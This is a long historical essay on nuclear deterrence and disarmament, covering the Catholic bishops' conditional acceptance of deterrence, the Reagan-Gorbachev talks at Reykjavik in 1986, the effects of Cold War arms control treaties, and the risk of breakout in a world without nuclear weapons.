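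By the simplest measure, the number of warheads, the bishops were right to keep their conditional acceptance of deterrence. The world's arsenals shrank by about two-thirds between 1986 and 2010, faster than most people expected in 1983. But the condition also concerned where the reductions would lead, and the nuclear-armed states were maintaining and replacing weapons that they had no plans to give up. The bishops had not said whether to judge progress by warhead counts or by governments' long-term plans, so people could disagree about whether the condition had been met.

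In 1998, 75 American bishops decided that the government had failed to meet the terms of 1983. Their statement, available as CCNR's *75 U.S. Catholic Bishops*, reviews those terms and condemns the policy of deterrence. The conference as a whole did not join them. John Paul II had accepted deterrence in 1982 on the understanding that it would lead to disarmament. In 2002 the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, told the United Nations that the old policies of deterrence "must lead now to concrete disarmament measures", according to Scoop's *Vatican Aide's U.N. Address on Disarmament*.

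Pope Francis withdrew the conditional permission for deterrence. In November 2017, a few weeks after the Holy See joined the new treaty banning nuclear weapons, he condemned possessing them as well as threatening to use them. At Hiroshima in November 2019, he called possession immoral. He stressed what the weapons do to people and the risk of an accident, both of which John Paul II had known about in 1982. Francis did not present his judgement as a review of the old conditions, so governments had no way to regain the permission by meeting them.

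Conditions like these are hard to enforce, even for someone willing to try. If the bishops had declared in 1988 that the government had broken the terms, it would have lost very little, while Catholics in missile crews and weapons factories would have had to choose between their jobs and their church. The bishops were answerable for them, and could always find enough progress to justify waiting a few more years. A condition works better when the party that breaks it suffers for it, and when whoever decides whether it has been broken does not mind the consequences of saying so.

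The American bishops have kept asking for arms control since then. In January 2021 their conference, now called the USCCB, urgently called for an extension of the New START treaty, which let the United States and Russia keep 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Thinking the weapons immoral is consistent with wanting a limit on them in the meantime, but the bishops were again supporting a treaty whose parties had no date for giving up their nuclear weapons.

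Leo XIV became pope in May 2025 and in August called security based on the threat of mutual destruction illusory. In his message for the World Day of Peace in January 2026, he wrote that nuclear deterrence rests on fear and domination by force rather than on law, justice and trust. John Paul II could have agreed with both statements in 1982 while accepting the weapons for the time being, so they alone don't show whether Leo shares Francis's view of possession.

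## The Reykjavik summit and its critics, 1986

The American bishops had accepted deterrence as a step towards disarmament without saying when it should end. On 15 January 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev proposed eliminating all nuclear weapons by the end of 1999. Nine months later, at a hastily arranged meeting in Reykjavik, he and Ronald Reagan agreed for a few minutes to eliminate their countries' weapons even sooner.

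*The USSR Proposes Disarmament* (Potyarkin and Kortunov, 1986), a Soviet collection, reprints the details of Gorbachev's plan. Over five to eight years the superpowers would halve the nuclear weapons that could reach each other's territory, to no more than 6,000 warheads each, and remove their medium-range missiles from Europe. The other nuclear powers would begin to join in by 1990, starting with a freeze, and all the nuclear powers would later scrap their short-range weapons and stop testing. Between 1995 and 1999 they would destroy their remaining nuclear weapons. The plan depended on both superpowers giving up "space strike weapons", by which Gorbachev mainly meant the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's research programme for a missile shield.

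The Soviet officials who drafted the January 1986 plan to abolish nuclear weapons thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse it. According to the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016), they wanted propaganda points and a strong negotiating position. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, reasoned that if the Americans did accept, the Soviet Union could fully use its advantage in conventional weapons. Both governments had treated complete disarmament much the same way around 1960. But Gorbachev thought Reagan might accept, and generals who had drafted a plan to eliminate nuclear weapons could hardly object to deep cuts.

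Reagan had told the Japanese parliament in 1983 that he dreamed of seeing nuclear weapons banished from the earth. In *Power and Peril in Reagan's Last Cold War Chapter*, James Graham Wilson (2025) writes that he was sceptical when he first read that Reagan had seriously sought abolition, but that twenty years of work on the records, much of it as a State Department historian, convinced him. When advisers briefed Reagan on Gorbachev's letter, he asked why they should wait until 2000 to abolish nuclear weapons.

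Most of those advisers were horrified. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, called Reagan's dream a disaster and opposed even discussing it in the National Security Council, in case the president ordered someone to plan for it. Secretary of State George Shultz, who would publicly call for abolition two decades later, told his department's arms controllers that Reagan thought it "a hell of a good idea" and that they should work out what it would require. Reagan's reply to Gorbachev that February endorsed the goal, but its only new offer was on medium-range missiles.

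### Two days of offers

The Americans went to Iceland expecting little. According to *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton 2006), a guide to both sides' documents, the best outcome hoped for in Shultz's briefing book was a compromise on missile warheads between the American figure of 5,500 and the Soviet figure of 6,400.

Gorbachev had something much larger in mind. On the morning of Saturday 11 October, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), he proposed halving strategic (long-range) weapons, including the heavy Soviet missiles that worried the Americans most. He also proposed removing all Soviet and American medium-range missiles from Europe, and offered to stop asking for British and French weapons to be counted. In return, both countries would promise to stay in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty for at least ten years and to keep research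 on space-based defences inside laboratories.

That afternoon Reagan suggested limits of 4,500 ballistic missile warheads and 1,500 air-launched cruise missiles. Gorbachev feared that arguments over limits for each type would never end. The National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) describes him handing Reagan a sheet of figures for both arsenals and proposing that both sides halve every category. Experts worked through the night and agreed on the outlines of a 50 percent cut.

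On Sunday morning Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on terms for medium-range missiles. Reagan would not accept a deal that left Soviet missiles in Asia untouched, since the Soviet Union could move them west. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) records that neither side would have any in Europe, the Soviet Union would keep 100 warheads in Asia, and the United States could keep 100 on its own territory. Gorbachev then complained that he had made all the concessions so far, and insisted that his proposals were a package, with no cuts unless they also agreed on the ABM Treaty.

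In the last session, on Sunday afternoon, they discussed what would happen after the first five years. Three different answers came up:

| What would go by the end of 1996 | What the two countries would still have |
|---|---|
| All offensive ballistic missiles (the American text) | Bombers, cruise missiles and battlefield weapons such as nuclear artillery |
| All strategic offensive arms (the Soviet text) | Shorter-range weapons, which Gorbachev wanted to deal with separately |
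| All nuclear weapons (agreed aloud, never written into a text) | None |

A ballistic missile can travel between the United States and the Soviet Union in about half an hour and cannot be recalled, while a bomber takes hours and can turn back. Eliminating only ballistic missiles would therefore have removed the weapons best suited to a surprise attack, but both countries could still have destroyed each other with slower weapons. This would have been a drastic form of arms control, whereas eliminating all nuclear weapons would have ended nuclear deterrence between them. The American proposal to eliminate only ballistic missiles also favored the United States, which was stronger in bombers, and Gorbachev asked why aircraft had been left out.

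Reagan replied that he had misunderstood what the Soviet side wanted. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), he added that it would be fine with him if they eliminated all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev said they could do that, and Shultz said, "Let's do it." In the Soviet version, the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), Reagan lists bombs, battlefield systems, cruise missiles and other weapons, and Gorbachev agrees to include them all. Reagan proposed that their negotiators in Geneva turn this into a treaty. Britain, France and China would have kept their weapons for the time being. But Reagan had said that morning that it was hard to imagine any country refusing to disarm if the two superpowers did so and told the others to follow.

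### Inside or outside the laboratory

Gorbachev then returned to the ABM Treaty. He wanted the agreement to ban testing parts of a missile defence in space, "except research and testing conducted in laboratories". Reagan offered to allow whatever research, development and testing the treaty permitted, but the two governments disagreed about what that was. The treaty banned the development and testing of space-based defences, and on the traditional reading this ruled out tests outside the laboratory. In 1985 Reagan's officials had adopted a broader reading that allowed them. Reagan's wording would have let each side keep its own interpretation, so it would not have secured the laboratory limit Gorbachev wanted.

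Reagan and Gorbachev had nearly settled their other disagreement, over what would happen after ten years. Reagan wanted both sides to be free to deploy defences. Gorbachev wanted them to negotiate first, but he conceded that by then they "could exercise all sorts of rights". Reagan's promise not to deploy a shield for ten years wasn't enough for Gorbachev, because a country that had spent those years testing in space could deploy one soon afterwards.

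Some invented numbers help explain his worry. Suppose a shield can stop 500 warheads. It is nearly useless against 10,000, but if disarmament cuts the attacking force to 600, only 100 get through. If the country with the shield strikes first and destroys most of the 600, perhaps none do. Deep cuts can therefore make a mediocre shield dangerous, and the danger is greatest shortly before the last missiles are dismantled.

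Reagan answered that by the time anyone could deploy a shield, there would be no missiles left for it to stop. He wanted the shield in case somebody hid a few missiles or a future madman built more, and compared it to the gas masks people kept after governments banned poison gas. He also offered to share the technology. Gorbachev said he could not take the offer seriously from a country that would not even sell the Soviet Union equipment for milk factories.

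Neither man was sure the shield would ever exist. Reagan said it might prove too expensive, and Soviet scientists had told Gorbachev that decoys and extra warheads could defeat it cheaply. Both also cited political pressure at home. Reagan had promised Americans not to give up SDI, and said the right wing was "kicking his brains out". Gorbachev said that if he allowed tests in space, people in Moscow would call him a fool. Reagan asked him to give way as a personal favour, Gorbachev refused, and they left.

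Reagan and Gorbachev may have been closer to agreement than this suggests. Near the end, Gorbachev said he would sign in two minutes if Reagan agreed to a ban on tests in space. That sounds narrower than confining all work to the laboratory, though in the American record he then repeated the laboratory wording. On 30 October the Soviet leadership discussed allowing tests in the air and at ground sites but not in space. Savranskaya and Blanton say Gorbachev had by then largely accepted Reagan's position. That overstates the shift, since Reagan had insisted on being free to test in space. The shift was still a real concession, but when the Soviet foreign minister raised the subject in November, Shultz would not discuss it.

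### The people who had managed deterrence

In public, the offer to abolish all nuclear weapons disappeared almost at once. In his televised *Address to the Nation on the Meetings With Soviet General Secretary Gorbachev* (1986), the day after the summit, Reagan said he had offered to eliminate all ballistic missiles. In the follow-up order he signed on 3 November, his staff left out what he and Shultz had said about going further. In December he told the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, that the Soviets had brought up the idea of eliminating all nuclear weapons. The Soviets had done so in January, but in both transcripts of the summit's last session it is Reagan who raises it.

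Margaret Thatcher heard a different version from Reagan by telephone. According to the British note of the call, released by No.10 (2015), Reagan said he had proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give up all their nuclear weapons within ten years. The editors of Thatcher's papers could not reconcile this with the American note.

Thatcher had already written to Reagan in February that Gorbachev's plan was dangerous and that a nuclear-free world would favour the East. The Soviet Union and its allies had larger conventional forces in Europe, and NATO relied on the threat of American nuclear weapons to make up the difference. More immediately, Reagan's offer to abolish ballistic missiles undermined the purchase of Trident missiles that she had defended against Labour in 1983.

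Thatcher flew to Camp David, the president's country retreat, in mid-November. Her adviser Charles Powell (1986) drafted speaking notes, *Camp David*, in which she was to praise Reagan for refusing to bargain away SDI and agree that a deal on medium-range missiles came first, though Britain would still have preferred one that left some American missiles in Europe. Their agreed statement gave priority to medium-range missiles and a 50 percent cut in strategic weapons, and confirmed that NATO still needed nuclear deterrence. It did not mention abolishing ballistic missiles. Even so, *Thatcher talks fail to bridge chasm*, by McEwan and Thomas (1986) in The Times, reported that Europe's step-by-step approach and Washington's grand vision remained far apart.

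Reagan had not asked the Joint Chiefs to study the abolition of ballistic missiles before he offered it. Afterwards he told them to plan how to achieve it by 1996 without increasing the risk to the United States or spending more than he had already budgeted. They gave him their first reactions on 19 December, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting*. Admiral William Crowe, their chairman, said that halving strategic forces in five years would not endanger deterrence, but he thought that eliminating ballistic missiles in ten would mean rethinking everything. The army's chief wanted $180 billion to modernise its ground forces in time. The head of the Marine Corps said that American protection of allies had really depended on ballistic missiles. Reagan assured them that he was not "living in a dream world".

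The following April, Frank Carlucci, Reagan's new national security adviser, sent him the Chiefs' full answer in *Elimination of Ballistic Missiles*. They said they could eliminate the missiles without more risk or without more cost, but not both. Keeping the risk constant would cost about $390 billion beyond existing plans, well over a year's American defence spending. About $110 billion of this would go on defences, because the United States had almost none against bombers and cruise missiles. Another $139 billion would pay mainly for more nuclear bombers and other replacements for the missiles, and $140 billion for conventional forces.

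In *JCS Meeting with the President*, a memo for Carlucci, William Cockell (1987) had already spotted a weakness in the Chiefs' case. If bombers and cruise missiles could deter the Soviet Union well enough, the Chiefs had less reason to ask for huge conventional forces as well. He thought they had asserted the need for those forces with little analysis. The final report did little to answer him, since it described the conventional spending as a hedge against Soviet actions that were hard to predict.

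Former officials concentrated on the medium-range missiles. In April 1987 Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger, whose administration had signed the ABM Treaty, warned in a joint newspaper article against removing them while the Soviets remained superior in conventional forces. They feared that West Europeans would lose confidence in American protection. Brent Scowcroft, formerly President Ford's national security adviser, objected on similar grounds. Nixon later wrote that no summit since Yalta had threatened Western interests so much. Yet *NSPG on Follow-up to Reykjavik* records that Fred Ikle, a Pentagon official, had told Crowe that the medium-range deal by itself would apparently satisfy the Chiefs' own military assessments.

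### The goal or the timetable

What would have changed the critics' minds helps show whether they objected to the goal or only to how Reagan pursued it. The Chiefs wanted more time, more money and reliable inspection. At another meeting, according to minutes from the Office of the Historian, Crowe said they had consistently supported reducing ballistic missiles and that the problem was the timetable. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called a world without such missiles a valuable objective in the much longer term. They may have meant it, but they advised putting the goal off without suggesting a new date, and officials who disliked the goal could have given the same advice without openly opposing it.

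However, Reagan had asked the Chiefs about missiles, not for a plan to eliminate all nuclear weapons, so their report is poor evidence of what they thought about abolition. Thatcher and Perle plainly rejected abolition as a goal. Thatcher would have opposed it on any timetable because she thought nuclear weapons had kept the peace in Europe. She wanted to keep some American missiles there even when the Soviet Union offered to remove its own.

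Arms controllers had their own reasons to hesitate over eliminating all ballistic missiles. Doing so would have removed the ten-warhead silo missiles they most wanted gone, but also the submarine missiles they most wanted to keep. Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior arms control adviser, doubted both SDI and abolition. He wanted to save the ABM Treaty and get large cuts in offensive weapons, which was roughly the bargain Gorbachev offered for the first five years.

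### How much was lost

Savranskaya and Blanton think the two leaders almost agreed to abolish nuclear weapons, and wonder what would have happened if Gorbachev had accepted Reagan's offer to share SDI and left him to keep his promise. The two sides' records differ in wording but never directly contradict each other, so there is little doubt that both men said they would abolish the weapons, or that they parted over whether to confine SDI testing to the laboratory. It is much less certain what would have happened if they had signed an agreement. Negotiators would have had to write a treaty, and the Senate would have had to approve it by a two-thirds majority, over the objections of the Joint Chiefs and most of the allies. Within weeks, the Iran-Contra scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had also badly weakened Reagan. James Graham Wilson says he does not know whether the scandal stopped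 Reagan from overruling the doubters.

Critics who thought the West had narrowly escaped disaster also had to assume that the two governments would have carried out the agreement. If the cuts would probably have stalled after the first 50 percent, the failure to agree mattered less than either side thought. The critics' argument about the allies was stronger, because the allies could lose confidence in American protection just from hearing that the president had offered to give up the missiles.

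The claim that Reykjavik made later cuts possible has more evidence behind it, though Reagan had already proposed scrapping medium-range missiles in 1981, and he and Gorbachev had accepted a 50 percent strategic cut in principle at Geneva in 1985. At Reykjavik Gorbachev made concessions on British and French weapons, missiles in Asia and heavy missiles, and he could not easily take them back afterward. James Graham Wilson credits the treaties that followed to Reagan's ambition and Nitze's skill inside the government as well as to Gorbachev. Gorbachev still had to drop his demand for a single package, which he did in February 1987 by offering to settle the medium-range missiles separately. That December he and Reagan signed a treaty eliminating those missiles, with SDI still unresolved.

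## What Cold War treaties did to the arsenals, 1963–1991

The superpowers had been making nuclear agreements for twenty-four years when Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on medium-range missiles in December 1987. The world's stock of warheads had more than tripled between 1960 and 1986. Abolitionists could say that the agreements had made this growth seem acceptable. Arms controllers could answer that the arsenals would have grown even more without them, and that the deep cuts after 1987 built on what negotiators had learned.

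| Agreement | What it limited | What it left free | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space | Underground tests; all weapons | The superpowers held 563 tests in 1964–73, against 517 in 1954–63 |
| Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), 1972 | Missile defences; launchers for long-range missiles | Warheads per missile; bombers; better missiles in place of old ones | The United States had about 5,000 warheads for long-range missiles in 1972 and 7,900 in 1979 |
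| SALT II, 1979 (never in force) | Launchers and bombers, with a lower ceiling for multi-warhead missiles | Total warheads; many new weapons | The American figure was about 8,100 in 1988; the Soviet stockpile grew until about 1986 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | All American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Similar missiles on ships and aircraft; the warheads themselves | The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 |
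| Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), 1991 | 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers, and 6,000 counted warheads, on each side | Stored warheads; short-range weapons; many bombs on bombers | Both sides met the limits by December 2001 |

The test figures are totals calculated from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, and the American warhead figures come from Historical Statistics of the United States. Until 1987 the superpowers could keep to every agreement and still improve or enlarge their arsenals. Critics point to three ways the agreements may have encouraged this.

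### The generals' price

To win Senate approval for a treaty, a president may have to promise sceptics new weapons spending or programmes, an exchange that can be called a ratification bargain. President Kennedy needed one in 1963. That April the Joint Chiefs of Staff were still arguing that the United States could stay ahead only by testing nuclear weapons in every environment. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, judge that the Chiefs' opposition would have doomed any treaty in the Senate.

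The Joint Chiefs of Staff eventually accepted a ban that allowed underground tests, and explained why in a secret statement, *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*, published by the Office of the Historian. They thought the treaty would make the Soviet lead in very large bombs permanent, but decided that the chance to deepen the quarrel between the Soviet Union and China and slow the spread of nuclear weapons outweighed this loss. They also wanted four safeguards: "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests, modern weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests quickly, and better monitoring of the other side.

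The United States and the Soviet Union tested somewhat more often after 1963 than before. The United States averaged about 18 tests a year through 1963 and 24 a year from then until its last test in 1992. The Soviet average rose from about 15 to 18. Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, exaggerated when he wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1989 that both sides tested at a far greater average rate than before. Neither country returned to the pace of 1962, when they held 175 tests between them. The safeguards kept testing at a high level but did not cause a sharp increase.

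The treaty also moved the superpowers' tests underground, where they released far less fallout. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 government study's tentative conclusion that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. Preventing more such deaths was a large benefit that warhead counts don't measure. Senator William Fulbright, who was steering the treaty through the Senate, assured colleagues that it was "not a ban-the-bomb treaty", according to the debate reprinted in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

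The bargain over SALT I was more explicit. Arms Control Wonk's *SALT's Rise and Fall* (2012) reports that Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, and Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, made their support conditional on funding for the Trident submarine, a new bomber and cruise missiles. In testimony republished by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), William Van Cleave, who had advised the American negotiators, told Congress that the officials defending the agreements called them unsatisfactory by themselves.

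Nixon wanted both the treaty and the weapons, but thought that Laird's open threat would provoke senators like Fulbright. In June 1972 he and his advisers agreed to say that each should "stand on their own feet". The Office of the Historian's transcript *Conversation Among President Nixon, Secretary of State Rogers, and the President's Assistant* records that he had also told Republican leaders that the United States was giving up nothing it could otherwise have had, because Congress would not pay for a larger build-up. He added that nobody could say this in testimony.

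It is harder to show that the bargain produced weapons the United States would not have built anyway. The Pentagon had wanted the new submarine before the treaty. President Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977, and Congress never paid for a missile defence site at Washington, though Laird had guaranteed in writing that it would. The bargain probably affected votes more, since a senator who had praised the treaty would find it awkward to oppose the submarine that came with it.

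Carter's officials hoped SALT II would have the same effect. According to *The Nitze Scenario*, they expected it to make Congress more willing to approve new long-range weapons, while Paul Nitze, who opposed the treaty, expected it to make Congress less willing. Some supporters of arms control eventually lost patience with this use of it. After a presidential commission recommended the MX missile partly as a source of bargaining leverage, the Federation of American Scientists' *Arms Control Scams and Legislating Arms Control* (1983) complained that arms control had become "the gift wrapping" for new weapons.

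### Limits on holes in the ground

SALT I limited launchers. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the United States could have 1,054 silos and up to 710 launch tubes on submarines, and the Soviet Union could have 1,618 silos and up to 950 tubes. *The SALT Process* observed that a launcher for a land-based missile is a hole in the ground, and that the danger comes from the warheads, which the agreement did not limit. Critics argue that such a limit leads to substitution, because a country that can't add launchers puts more warheads on each missile.

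American warheads for long-range missiles rose from about 2,700 in 1969 to 5,000 in 1972 and 7,900 in 1979, while the number of launchers hardly changed. More than two-fifths of the increase came before SALT I was signed in 1972. The Federation of American Scientists' *SALT 1* notes that the United States had added no launchers since 1967 and was already fitting multiple warheads. Henry Kissinger later wrote in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* that the American totals in SALT I were exactly those the Pentagon had chosen long before. If so, the limits on launchers can't have pushed the United States into adding warheads instead.

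The limit probably affected the Soviet Union more. It had been adding about 200 land-based missiles a year during the talks, and after 1972 it concentrated on putting several warheads on each. At 200 new silos a year, it would have had about 3,000 by 1979 and could have put multiple warheads on the extra missiles too, though construction would probably have slowed at some point. The Soviet warhead total kept rising, but the agreement may have kept it lower than it would otherwise have been.

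A ban on multiple warheads would have done much more. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications of these warheads more carefully. Michael Krepon wrote in Arms Control Wonk (2016) that Kissinger and everyone else involved in deciding not to seek a ban had known what would follow. Edmund Muskie, a former senator and secretary of state, recalled in the Los Angeles Times' *Kissinger the Revisionist* that the Senate had warned Kissinger by an overwhelming vote. According to Kieninger's *Diverting the Arms Race*, some State Department officials supported a ban, but Nixon and Kissinger hoped to restore American superiority and misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would develop its own multiple warheads.

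Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) describes how the growing number of Soviet warheads later helped to justify a massive American build-up. The limits on offensive weapons in SALT I failed by the arms controllers' own standard, because both countries ended up with more of the missiles that give an advantage to whoever strikes first. The limits on missile defences lasted much longer, holding each side to 200 interceptors, later 100, until the United States left the treaty in 2002. Nixon doubted that Congress would have paid for many more anyway.

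### What happened to the protesters

Abolitionists also feared that a partial success would lead people to stop campaigning. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, gave most of the credit for the 1963 treaty to two protest groups, the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy and Women Strike for Peace, according to Wittner's *The Power of Protest* (2004). Public concern collapsed after the treaty. A 1984 article by the historian Paul Boyer on Americans' retreat from anti-nuclear activism cites polls in which 64 percent of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959 and 16 percent did in 1964.

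The Joint Chiefs' most serious reservation about the test ban was that "euphoria" would make Western countries less willing to pay for defence. The public did relax and mostly stopped protesting against nuclear weapons, but it kept paying for them.

Many protesters had reason to stop after the treaty, because they had joined over radioactive fallout in their children's milk and the treaty dealt with most of that. Others turned to opposing the Vietnam War. But the loss of pressure mattered when Carter tried to negotiate a ban on all tests in the late 1970s, because his chief negotiator, Herbert York, had no mass movement to help him overcome resistance from officials. Zuckerman recounts that York found some American and British officials determined to block progress whatever their leaders wanted.

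Campaigners against testing kept going after the 1987 treaty while the wider movement shrank. They still had a definite demand, an end to testing, which the treaty had done nothing to meet. Wittner describes mass arrests at the Nevada test site and a sister movement in Soviet Kazakhstan that helped close the test site there. In 1992 Congress suspended American tests and required negotiations for a complete ban.

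### Article VI and three critics

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was mainly meant to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons, and states without them promised not to acquire them. Article VI also contains the best-known promise of nuclear disarmament in any Cold War treaty. In it, all the parties undertook "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament. The article set no deadline and named nobody to judge whether a government was trying. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised unanimously that the duty includes bringing negotiations on nuclear disarmament to a conclusion, but the court could not enforce this.

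Alva Myrdal, who headed Sweden's disarmament policy from 1962 to 1973, objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty before it was finished. The Wilson Center's *Historicizing the Hegemonic Nuclear Order* quotes her asking in 1966 why an eleventh commandment against nuclear weapons should "only be valid for some". She wanted to combine the treaty with a ban on all nuclear tests and an end to making plutonium and uranium for weapons. These measures would have stopped more countries from building a bomb and halted the superpowers' arms race. She called it a riddle that the great powers preferred an ineffective pledge that only brought them criticism. They most likely preferred it because it required almost nothing of them, while her measures would have limited their own weapons programs.

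In her 1976 book *The Game of Disarmament*, Myrdal held both superpowers responsible for the danger, though according to Kirkus Reviews she accused the United States of starting the build-up and sabotaging several chances to disarm. She objected to partial agreements only when they left the superpowers free to keep building up their arsenals. Her critique is more useful than a general suspicion of arms control because it can be applied to each treaty by asking what the states that drafted it had to give up.

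Dieter Senghaas, a West German peace researcher, argued around 1970 that deterrence was a system of "organised peacelessness", in which each country's armed forces, industries and bureaucracies drove its armament more than its rival's actions did. If so, an agreement that leaves those institutions alone will only redirect their work. The history of multiple warheads supports him. The United States kept deploying them after the 1972 treaty limited missile defences, even though overwhelming such defences had been one of the original reasons for them. But his theory does not easily explain how Gorbachev reversed Soviet policy within a few years while the same institutions were still in place.

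The British historian E. P. Thompson made a similar argument in 1980, in an essay on what he called "exterminism". He thought the arms race in both blocs had a momentum that nobody had chosen or controlled. He put little faith in talks over the balance of forces, because they gave governments a reason to build more weapons to bargain with. He helped write an appeal for a Europe free of nuclear weapons from Poland to Portugal, and wanted citizens of both blocs to bypass their governments and work together.

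### How a slogan became a treaty

Mary Kaldor, one of Thompson's colleagues in that campaign, had a drink with Richard Burt of the State Department on the evening of 18 November 1981. Reagan had just proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would not deploy its new medium-range missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Wittner writes in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement on the Administration* that Burt told her with a chuckle that the idea came from the protesters' banners, which read "No cruise, no Pershing, no SS-20".

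The banners may not have been the only source, since Burt was enjoying the joke and West German Social Democrats had also been discussing a "zero solution" that year. But Reagan later linked the proposal to the demonstrations in Europe. Other officials liked it because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse, which would let the United States deploy its missiles. Richard Perle, who promoted the proposal within the government, recalled that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had hesitated at first because he feared the Soviets would accept.

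Gorbachev did accept the proposal. By then Reagan's government had defended it in public for years, and Secretary of State George Shultz thought abandoning it would be "political dynamite". Kenneth Adelman, who ran the government's arms control agency, said they "had to take yes for an answer". The protesters had failed to keep the missiles out of Europe in 1983, but they had given Reagan a reason to make an offer he could not easily withdraw. This is better evidence of a movement's influence than anything the American freeze campaign could point to, though the agreement also required a Soviet leader willing to give up far more missiles than the Americans did.

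Each side also sent inspectors to check that the other complied. Zuckerman reports that the inspectors watched the destruction of 945 Soviet missiles and 324 American ones in the treaty's first year.

### Treaties, Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War

Defenders of arms control see these inspections as the result of decades of patient work. Paul Doty, a biochemist and longtime arms controller, argued in Daedalus in 1991 that a series of agreements could bring the arms race under control if negotiators avoided mindless cuts and endless talks. In *Re-thinking the Unthinkable*, Gallagher credits the agreements of the 1960s and 1970s with helping to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, restrain the arms race and manage crises, but she also says SALT provoked a backlash in the United States instead of building momentum for larger cuts.

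Zuckerman gives the negotiators less credit. He says the Soviet Union accepted inspectors because its leaders made a political decision, after which officials needed barely a year to work out the details. That is true, but it probably helped that the two sides had been discussing these missiles on and off since 1981. Negotiators alone could not have overcome a refusal over inspections like the one that had ended the talks on a complete test ban, but they could act quickly once leaders changed their minds.

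It is also hard to credit treaties with most of the reduction in warheads. The American stockpile fell from 31,255 warheads in 1967 to 22,217 in 1989, according to Pentagon figures quoted in The Physics Factbook's *Number of Nuclear Warheads*, although no treaty had required it to shrink. The United States was scrapping older weapons while adding warheads to its long-range missiles. Kristensen and Norris point out that arms control agreements have traditionally not required countries to destroy warheads and have not covered short-range weapons or those in storage.

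Even START I required smaller cuts than the halving of long-range weapons that officials and journalists routinely described. A 1990 analysis kept by the Federation of American Scientists called that description a misperception. The limit of 1,600 missiles and bombers required cutting the American total at the time by about 13 percent and the Soviet total by 35 percent. The limit of 6,000 warheads allowed each side to keep more than that number, because a bomber loaded with ordinary nuclear bombs counted as one warhead.

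The fastest cuts came without a treaty. On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home its land-based short-range nuclear weapons from overseas and remove such weapons from its ships. Gorbachev announced similar withdrawals on 5 October. Wittner argues that fear of renewed protests in Western Europe changed American policy on short-range missiles there. That fear helps explain why Bush had already shelved plans to modernise the missiles, but by the autumn of 1991 he was more worried about who would control the Soviet weapons if the Soviet Union broke up.

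Brookings' *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996* estimates that American warheads awaiting dismantlement rose from 752 in 1990 to 5,261 in 1992. START I did not take effect until December 1994, so it cannot have required those retirements. Gorbachev's change of policy and the end of the Cold War explain most of the early reductions and why the superpowers could agree on START I.

The record therefore gives little support to the idea that one partial treaty leads to the next until the weapons are gone. It also doesn't show that the treaties preserved the arsenals, since both governments wanted their weapons regardless. The legitimation argument best fits the years after 1963, when a treaty that still allowed testing helped quiet opponents of testing.

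The Senate had no vote on Bush's withdrawals, so he did not have to promise the Joint Chiefs any new weapons to win its approval. But while inspectors under the 1987 treaty had counted every SS-20, nobody inspected these withdrawals, and five years later Brookings still found a great deal of uncertainty about how many short-range nuclear weapons Russia had.

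## Would a world without nuclear weapons be stable?

In the 1990s nobody knew how many short-range nuclear weapons Russia had, but this did little harm. The United States had thousands of warheads and could retaliate whether Russia had a few hundred more or fewer. If both countries had promised to own none, the same uncertainty would have been alarming. The best argument against abolition starts from this point. Those who make it grant that governments might one day sincerely give up their weapons, but ask what would happen if one of them changed its mind.

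Breakout is when a state secretly or suddenly acquires weapons that an agreement forbids. A government could hide some warheads while everyone else destroyed theirs, or it could disarm honestly and rebuild its arsenal years later, which specialists call reconstitution. Hidden warheads are hard for inspectors to find because they are small and can stay in one place. Rebuilding takes buildings, machines and hundreds of people, which gives inspectors more to notice, but they may have only a few weeks to notice it. A secret project during a pause in AI development would raise a similar risk of breakout.

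### Twenty hidden warheads

Suppose a country secretly keeps 20 warheads. If its rival has 1,000, the 20 are nearly useless, because firing them would leave the rival with hundreds to fire back. They would not achieve much against 100 warheads on submarines at sea either. But if the rival has none, the country has a monopoly. Inspectors who could reliably find a hidden stock of 100 warheads, but not one of 20, would be good enough for a treaty that allowed each side 1,000 but not nearly good enough for one that allowed none.

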